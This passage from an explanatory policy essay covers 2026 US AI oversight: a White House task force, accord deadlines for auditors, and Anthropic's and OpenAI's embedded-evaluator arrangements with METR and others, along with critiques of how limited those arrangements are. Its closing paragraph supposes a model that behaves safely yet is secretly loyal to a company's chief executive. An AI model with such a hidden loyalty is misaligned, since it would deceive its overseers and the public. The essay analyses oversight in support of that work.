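In October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, will lead it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. A body with that purpose may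 be reluctant to weaken the leading American company, which Cotra's argument might require.

The accord got its first deadlines in December. The companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January.

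Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the access matters. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which testers cannot examine through the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but the Hugging Face case supports the conclusion.

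On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

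OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and considers the assessors credible partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size, as Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He contrasts them with large banks' resident examination teams, which have rotating staff and decades of experience. NDTV adds that the companies choose their own reviewers, and that both had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish.

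These arrangements provide some of the transparency that Rost's accountability condition requires, but much less power to impose penalties. An embedded evaluator can publish a warning but cannot order a company to stop. To address Cotra's concern, evaluators would also have to inspect how the company trained the model and who could change its instructions, because a model that never hacks anyone or helps make a weapon could still be secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.
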